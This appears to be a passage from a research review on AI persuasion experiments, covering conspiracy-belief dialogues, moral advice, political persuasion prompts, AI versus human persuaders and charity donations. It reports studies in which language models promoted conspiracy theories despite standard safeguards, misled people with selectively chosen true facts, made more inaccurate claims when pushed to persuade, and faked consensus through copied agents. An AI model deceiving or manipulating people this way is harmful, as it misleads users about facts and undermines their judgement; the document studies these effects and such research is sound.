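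If nobody tells copies of one language model what to conclude, their agreement is weak evidence for the answer. A model sometimes gives different answers on different runs, so five matching answers suggest that the first was not a random error. But if the model learned something false in training, every copy is likely to repeat it. Agreement among different models is a better check, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

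Agreement among agents can be even weaker evidence if they have talked to one another. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) put one language-model agent with six others in an experiment modelled on Asch's. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six shared an opinion and 32.6% when only three did. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) looked for conformity in votes between two options where neither was correct, so the other voters' opinions could not help the model find the right answer. When agents reach a consensus through discussion, several of them may therefore just be following one agent's opinion.

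If true, the line "Seven in ten people who took this survey gave something" summarises hundreds of separate decisions by people with money to lose. If the Village Schools Fund instead put five agents in the chat and each said it had given fifty cents, the survey-taker would see the result of one decision by the fund. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can create such an "artificial majority" cheaply by copying agents. To judge whether the agents' agreement means anything, the survey-taker would need to know whether they run on the same model and whether someone told them what to conclude, which a chat window doesn't normally show.

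## Experiments that add, remove or change the reasons

The photocopier study did not settle whether a reason persuades people through its content or just because someone gives one. Language models make this easier to test, because researchers can keep a chatbot's recommendation and remove the argument for it, or tell the model to persuade people without evidence. The results seem to contradict each other, since people followed advice on a moral dilemma just as readily when it came without an argument, but a chatbot discussing conspiracy theories lost most of its effect when it stopped giving facts.

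### Moral advice with the argument cut out

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge onto the track, which will kill him. Participants had to say whether pushing him was right. In earlier research, most people said it wasn't.

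Before answering, each participant read a short exchange in which someone asked an adviser about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote the adviser's answer, which contained one sentence recommending for or against the sacrifice and several more arguing for that recommendation. For about half of the participants, the researchers deleted the argument and kept the recommendation. They also told some participants that the adviser was ChatGPT and the rest that it was a moral adviser, which made eight groups. The table shows how many people in each group thought that pushing the stranger was right.

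| Adviser and answer | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and the argument added nothing to it. A rough calculation from these figures puts the argument's average contribution between −16 and 3 points, so it helped very little, if at all.

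Participants did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated ChatGPT's advice 3.95 for plausibility when it came with an argument and 3.29 when it didn't. They also thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser, yet followed its advice about as often. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice as an easy way out, and then look for a justification. In support of this, people who followed advice they thought came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who followed identical advice they thought came from a moral adviser. The ChatGPT group may have credited the argument because they couldn't appeal to the adviser's authority. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone felt relieved to get advice, so the idea that people use it as a way out remains a guess.

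The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many people would have approved of pushing the stranger without it. The researchers kept only participants who could later name both the adviser and the recommendation. Excluding people who had paid little attention probably made the advice look more influential than it was.

The researchers took the arguments from conversations in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. By the time they wrote the paper, ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to take sides. Participants read somebody else's conversation, so they couldn't raise their own doubts. The result therefore applies to short arguments that weren't tailored to the reader, and a newer model might do better in a live conversation.

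### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiments on conspiracy theories used arguments that addressed each person's own reasons for believing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2,190 believers described a theory and their evidence for it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that took about eight minutes. A randomly chosen group discussed an unrelated subject instead.

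In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. That is roughly a fifth of the starting level. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not faded. Even if the 14% who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. In the large British study of political issues, by contrast, more than half of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared after one month.

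These results show that the conversations worked, but not why. The model gave evidence, but it was also polite, wrote at length and appeared neutral. To find out which of these mattered, the same researchers changed them one at a time.

### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers to the standard dialogue with GPT-4 or to one of seven variations. Two variations changed how the researchers measured belief, to check that the measurement hadn't produced the effect.

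| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
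| Model uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The researchers had told the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. The abstract of an earlier version of *Just the facts* reported that this approach had no effect, but the newer analysis finds a small one. Persuasion may not account for all of the 3.8 points, since the experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated subject. A second experiment included such a group, and its members' belief fell by 1.4 points after chats about subjects such as cats and dogs.

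The other features could still matter a little. Each comparison could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. Warning people about the AI's aim might therefore reduce the effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it.

When the model couldn't use facts, its specific factual claims dropped from about 13 per conversation to 0.7, and it used stories and analogies instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it also asked people to think about those whom the events had affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. So the experiment partly compares reasons with examples, and the reasons were more persuasive. The comparison may not have been fair, because a model that isn't allowed to reason at all will probably tell stories that prove little. The instruction also removed facts, sources and precise detail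 together, so we can't tell which of them mattered most.

The short version roughly halved the number of words and cut the number of factual claims by a third, but it reduced belief at least as much as the standard dialogue did. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. Experiments on political issues test this more directly.

The transcripts are consistent with the experiment. A score one standard deviation higher for facts and evidence in the model's first message was associated with a 4.9-point larger drop in belief, and the same increase for citing sources and experts with a 3.2-point larger drop. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. Because the ratings covered only the first message, people's later replies could not have influenced them, but what people wrote about their theory beforehand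 could have.

Most participants who changed their minds also credited the model's facts and logic, and the random removal of facts supports what they said. Their statements alone would be weak evidence. The people who followed advice on the footbridge, for example, may have found it plausible only after following it.

The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message the model wrote for that person. The single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Similarly, in the earlier result for genetically modified food, a list of arguments and answers worked as well as a chatbot. Most of the effect seems to come from the text, though conversation may add something.

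Tailored arguments also worked when the events were only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought it was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Conversations with a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else. The effects in the 2024 experiments were larger, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. The difference may be because little evidence was available in the first few days, though the comparison group and the participants also differed.

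### Whether the persuader seems human

If facts account for most of the persuasion, they should persuade people whoever seems to be presenting them. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model was equally persuasive when presented as an AI or as a human expert, supports this. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on the 100-point scale, or 12% of the starting level, and belief in other unsupported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5 points. Not everyone believed the label, however. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about the speaker as a human and 21% suspected an AI.

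In the COVID-19 experiment in *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, by contrast, belief fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when the model posed as a student, a journalist or a social worker. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they had talked to a human, and had no similar reason to exclude people who had seen the AI label. The doubters resembled the others in age, education and starting belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general and so harder to persuade. If so, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was.

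In a third set of experiments, people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they thought was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against their view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also argued back less.

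The reason may be that people see little point in trying to change an AI's position. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people therefore spent less effort defending their own views, which left them more open to the AI's case. This is plausible, but the researchers controlled only the label, not how much people argued, so some participants may have argued less because they already found the AI convincing. In the COVID-19 experiment, the label made no clear difference to how much people argued back.

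The topics might explain why these three results differ. There is little hard evidence about the best time to exercise, so people's attitude to the speaker may count for more, and some people are especially wary of AI when it discusses their health. Nobody has tested this by using the same labels on several topics. People are also less persuaded by a chatbot they see as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points.

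When people argue less with a chatbot, they lose chances to test its reasons. Someone who tells the Village Schools Fund's chatbot that a claim sounds wrong may get a better reason or expose a bad one, but they may never question the claim if they think the chatbot can't change its position.

### Reasons that are false or misleading

Factual claims can persuade people even when they are false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told a language model to argue either for or against the theory. When they didn't tell it to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards did not prevent this. People rated the model as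 more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.8. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really do so, and belief fell by 14 points. It often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information.

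The instruction did not remove the effect completely, because the model could still mislead people with true statements by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Another model rated the accuracy of the individual claims, and the average scores were almost the same for claims supporting the theories (90 out of 100) and claims against them (91). A fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time could easily miss this kind of deception.

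Other results were more encouraging. When a second chatbot corrected the false arguments immediately afterwards, people typically ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote such theories. The participants were undecided at the start, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot could persuade firm sceptics.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested the effect of a false reason separately from that of a false verdict, much as the footbridge experiment tested argument and advice separately. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is TRUE"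 or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32 points, so the verdict accounted for about two thirds of the total increase.

It also mattered whether the explanation was logically valid, which Danry and colleagues defined as meaning that its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones, a gap as large as the average effect of having an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any reason will persuade people. But sensitivity to logic offers only limited protection, because a false explanation can be valid. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not clearly harder to mislead, and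 those who thought they knew the topic well were somewhat easier to mislead with a false explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings were already closer to the truth, so honest explanations had less to change. Danry and colleagues also mislabelled at least one item. They treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The main results come from the headlines, so this mistake probably doesn't affect them.

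An honest explanation can also mislead people if it supports a wrong prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each. Half predicted whether students had passed a course, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave a prediction for every case and was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

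Marusich and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tested detectably changed how often people were right, though with 40 people in each group, they could have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly increase reliance, and they slowed people down.

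This result makes sense because the model based its explanations on details that participants could already see in a table, such as a student's absences and weekly study time. The model could explain a wrong prediction as fluently as a right one, so its explanations gave people little help in telling the two apart.

### Why the results conflict

Perhaps an argument adds to the effect of a bare recommendation only when people learn something relevant from it. The footbridge dilemma already includes all the relevant facts. An adviser can point out that five lives are more than one, or that it is wrong to use a person as a tool, but participants could probably think of both arguments themselves. By contrast, someone who believes NASA faked the moon landings may not know why the flag in the photographs seems to fly without wind. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the model's replies included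 the claim that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge.

The headline experiment doesn't fit this explanation very well. Whether a headline is true is a factual question, and the explanations shown to readers contained details that were new to many of them, yet the verdict alone produced most of the effect. A second explanation is that reasons matter more when people are already committed to a view. Few people have a strong opinion about a headline they have just read, and many may be unsure about the footbridge, so an adviser's verdict can settle the question for them. Believers in conspiracy theories started with a belief rating of about 80 out of 100 and had just written down their evidence, which a verdict alone would have left unanswered.

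Both explanations could be partly right. The existing experiments can't separate them, because the most firmly held beliefs they tested were all about facts, and there were no facts to add to the only dilemma they tested.

A new version of the footbridge experiment could start by asking everyone whether pushing the stranger is right and how sure they are. Half would read that he is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and the other half would not be told whether he is. The adviser would then recommend pushing him, and would argue to half of each group that his weight is certain to stop the trolley. Another group would get no advice, to measure how many people change their minds without it.

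If the argument helps because it gives people new information, it should help only those who hadn't already read about the stranger's weight. If it helps because of commitment, it should help mainly those who were sure at the start that pushing him was wrong, whether or not they knew about his weight. The experiment would need about 2,500 people who receive advice, roughly twice as many as in the original study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how much the argument helps the two halves.

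## Experiments that compare facts with stories and norms

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, most of the persuasion came from facts, but the participants held beliefs that facts could correct. Political opinions also depend on values and loyalties, so a good story, or information about what other people think, might change them more effectively. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They prompted language models to use different persuasion strategies and measured how much each prompt changed people's opinions.

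The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals who took part more than once. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant about one of 707 British political issues. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most advanced commercial models of the time.

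### Eight strategy prompts

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. Under the basic prompt, the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and it moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points on average. Under the information prompt, it was told to present plenty of facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 10.60 points, or 27% more.

The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one. The last column gives the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment, where the basic prompt produced 4.3.

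| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Difference from basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| All strategies | Choose freely among the other approaches | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that others agree, especially similar or important people | +0.04 | 12.0 |
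| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The storytelling and norms prompts did almost exactly as well as the basic prompt. Each difference is accurate to within about half a point, so a large benefit is unlikely. Models with these prompts still moved opinions by about eight points. The experiments therefore show that telling a model to use stories or social proof added nothing to the effect of the basic prompt. They don't show that stories and social proof fail to persuade people.

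A better storyteller might have been more persuasive. The storytelling prompt called for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, so any first-person story was invented. The timing may also have put stories at a disadvantage. In the memory experiments described earlier, the effect of a statistic faded much faster over a day than the effect of a story, but here people gave their opinions straight after the chat. The researchers questioned some participants again a month later, but their figures for that follow-up combine all eight prompts.

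Human persuaders didn't gain from stories either. In the later contests between people and AI, run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the human persuaders said that in 71% of conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, this is weaker evidence than the results from randomly assigned prompts, but it is consistent with them.

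### Tailoring, conversation and a month's delay

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested whether a model is more persuasive when it knows something about the person. In some conversations, the model received the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers had also trained the model on details such as age, gender and party. This information added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

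Similarly, an elaborate profile of each user made almost no difference when a scripted chatbot argued about university fees. Responding to a person may still help. A model without a profile also reads everything the person types, so the comparison measures only what the extra information adds.

At first, conversation had a larger effect than tailoring. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. After a month, the message's effect had fallen to 3.0 points and the conversation's to 3.2, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the conversation could still have an advantage of a point or so. A campaign trying to change opinions a month before a vote might still gain little from replacing its leaflets with chatbots, provided that people read the leaflets.

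In US experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that these experiments were smaller. A small experiment could easily miss a difference of three points, let alone half a point.

### What one more claim is worth

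To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in every conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o found 466,769 such claims in the persuaders' messages. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87).

The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinions for each prompt, and fitted a straight line to these averages. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion on the 100-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

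The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The eight prompts differed in more than the number of claims, and the correlation between claims and persuasion is very uncertain.

A straight line also fits some of the results badly. In the third experiment, the information prompt added about 17 claims to the basic prompt's four. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added more than five points of persuasion, but they added 2.8. The norms prompt added nearly eight claims, which should have added more than two points, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic prompt.

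The first of these results suggests that additional claims persuade less once a conversation already contains many, and the second suggests that some kinds of claim persuade less than others. "Seven in ten people who took this survey gave something" and "Fifty cents buys an exercise book and two pencils" each count as one fact-checkable claim, but only the claim about school supplies describes what a donation would do. Many of the extra claims under the norms prompt were presumably about who agreed with a policy, which is weak evidence of whether the policy would work.

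### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of all claims did. But the information prompt lowered this share for all four models in the third experiment, as the table shows. Each cell gives the figure for the other seven prompts first, then the figure for the information prompt.

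| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, someone talking to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o heard roughly 17 accurate claims instead of seven, but also about ten inaccurate ones instead of two, with nothing to indicate which claims were accurate.

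Other ways of making models more persuasive also came with lower accuracy. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their training after the main stage. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training a model with ten times as much computation was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points in persuasion. Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several drafts raised the effect of a small open model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the level of the older GPT-4o. Across the open models, this method reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

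The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. In the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims each, and 30% of these were inaccurate.

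The false claims probably weren't what made these models persuasive. When researchers told one model to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The models may have made false claims because they ran short of accurate ones when they had to produce 30 facts in nine minutes.

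The two human fact-checkers agreed well with the automatic accuracy scores (a correlation of 0.84), but they checked only messages from the older GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models in the table. Nobody checked by hand whether the scores were equally reliable for Grok-3.

### AI against skilled persuaders

If AI persuades people by supplying facts quickly, it should have an advantage even over people who argue for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this with models that used the same information prompt. The people being persuaded discussed one of ten British policies by text, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were writing to a person or a program.

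The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies and spent about eight hours on paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Later, the team hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

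| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader seems to have matched AI's average. The researchers estimated an effect for every worker and debater, and the best of them, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI in the same analysis. Most of these people had only a couple of dozen conversations or fewer, though, so the researchers could have missed a rare exception. People who started out against a policy were also more likely to support it after talking to AI (48%) than after talking to a person (24% to 34%, depending on the group).

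For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its prompt, and see how much each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The coaching analysis estimated the AI's effect separately for each study, so it put the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points instead of the 4.6 in the table.

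Slowing the AI down had a much bigger effect. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

This shows that AI's advantage depended on writing more, writing faster or both, since the researchers changed length and speed together. They favour length as the explanation, because it lets a model make more claims. The persuadees' ratings fit this. The restrictions lowered ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood by only 6 or 7. Speed might still matter, because someone who gets 300 words at once has little time to think of objections, whereas someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words can prepare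 a reply.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than preferences between candidates, whom many people have judged long before an election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. They report that the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. In Massachusetts, conversations also had a large effect on support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

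The comparison with adverts is indirect because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments with different participants. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the research, the people who talked to the AI also knew that it would try to persuade them, and it isn't clear that a real campaign would have the same effect.

The models argued mainly with relevant facts and evidence and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting their opponents. Vargiu and Nai worry in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when a model is told to be truthful. One campaign's voters could therefore hear more falsehoods than another's, even if both campaigns told the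 same model to be truthful.

A model that uses facts may persuade people for other reasons. Lin and colleagues therefore also told a model not to use facts, and concluded that facts made the model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. The same objection applies to the conspiracy experiment in which the model had to argue without evidence. The information prompt avoids this problem because it adds an instruction without forbidding anything.

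### An instruction that stopped working

Chen and colleagues tested the British study's information prompt on newer models. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 American participants and covered the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many more people in a hundred supported the chatbot's side after talking to it than in the control group.

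| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, had mixed results for Gemini and made GPT substantially less persuasive. The evidence for the gains is weak. In the August experiment, no gain was larger than two points, and chance could explain each one. In the November experiment, the estimates for Claude and Grok had standard errors of two to five points, so their gains of about three points are not convincing either. The losses for the two GPT models are larger and appear in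 both experiments.

These losses are puzzling because earlier OpenAI models had gained the most from the same prompt. In the British study, it made GPT-4.5 five points more persuasive. Newer models may already supply enough evidence without being told to, so an instruction to supply more pushes out other things that work. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often suggested something the person could do, and Chen and colleagues think this may be why it persuaded people so well. With the information prompt, models in general cited more sources and numbers and appealed less to moral values. The transcripts suggest this explanation but can't confirm it. The two studies also differed in country, how they measured opinions, and the number of issues (two versus 707).

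Even so, the results limit the conclusions we can draw from the British study. It found that telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or norms, for models available up to early 2025. For later models, the benefit of that instruction depends on what they do without it. Chen and colleagues didn't test storytelling or norms prompts, so their experiments can't show whether facts still persuade people better than stories.

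### More reasons, better reasons or an air of knowledge

If making more claims does persuade people, each one might add a little to the effect. A long list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might conclude, without weighing the claims at all, that someone with so many facts must be right, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for people who aren't paying much attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

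Some results favour the idea that people respond to an impression of knowledge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Across prompts, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90, at least as strongly as the number of claims did. The researchers take this as further evidence that information persuades people. But people can feel informed without being so, and those who had just changed their minds may have said they had learned a lot to explain why.

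People were also bad at telling true claims from false ones. In the contests with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Truth does not seem to be what makes a claim persuasive. This doesn't show that people ignore what a claim says, however, because a false claim is still a reason to someone who believes it.

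Other results are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet GPT-4.5 was nearly four points more persuasive. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, but they did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Two earlier results are consistent with this. Named sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion in the transcripts that Chen and colleagues rated, and shorter replies worked at least as well as long ones in the conspiracy experiments.

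The content of the claims therefore seems to matter, as well as their number. The diminishing returns are consistent with a search for the right argument.

Once a persuader has answered the doubt that was holding someone back, further claims add little. Sounding knowledgeable could also have diminishing returns, since the thirtieth fact may not make a speaker seem any better informed than the twentieth.

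An experiment could test whether people respond to the content of facts or only to how knowledgeable the chatbot seems, by keeping the number of claims the same and changing their relevance. The Village Schools Fund's chatbot could give some people ten facts about what donations buy, and others ten equally accurate facts about the year the fund began, the size of its office and the names of its trustees. If people respond only to how knowledgeable the chatbot seems, both groups should donate the same amount.

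### Facts and real money

Persuading people about a policy doesn't necessarily lead them to act, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a fourth study in which persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, given the prompt about what an individual gift achieves.

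Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The AI's lead in pence is more reliable than this ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The setting may also have suited the AI, since the canvassers had to write every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text. The result applies to typed appeals, and a canvasser might do better on a doorstep.

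Neither the chat with the AI nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on giving about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. This may not matter much to a charity that wants a single gift, but it would matter to one that hopes for regular donors.

The AI was prompted to give a concrete account of what a small sum does, the same kind of reason as the exercise book and two pencils. That reason may not explain the donations, because persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all its methods. Every conversation with the AI used the same prompt, so the study can't show whether a story like Grace's would have raised more or less money.

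## Experiments on purchases, petitions and donations

The canvasser study measured what people did with real money, whereas most of the evidence on facts, stories and norms concerns what people think. A shop only needs a customer to pick one product over another, which may be easier than changing someone's views, because a person browsing for a novel often has no firm preference to overcome.

### Five ways to promote a book

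Salvi and colleagues ran their book-choice experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive after the study. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out their price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.)

The software randomly marked one in five search results as sponsored. It never showed the same title twice in a session, so no book could switch between sponsored and unsponsored. Because the marking was random, sponsored books suited shoppers as well as the others did, on average, and a shopper who wasn't influenced would pick one about 20% of the time.

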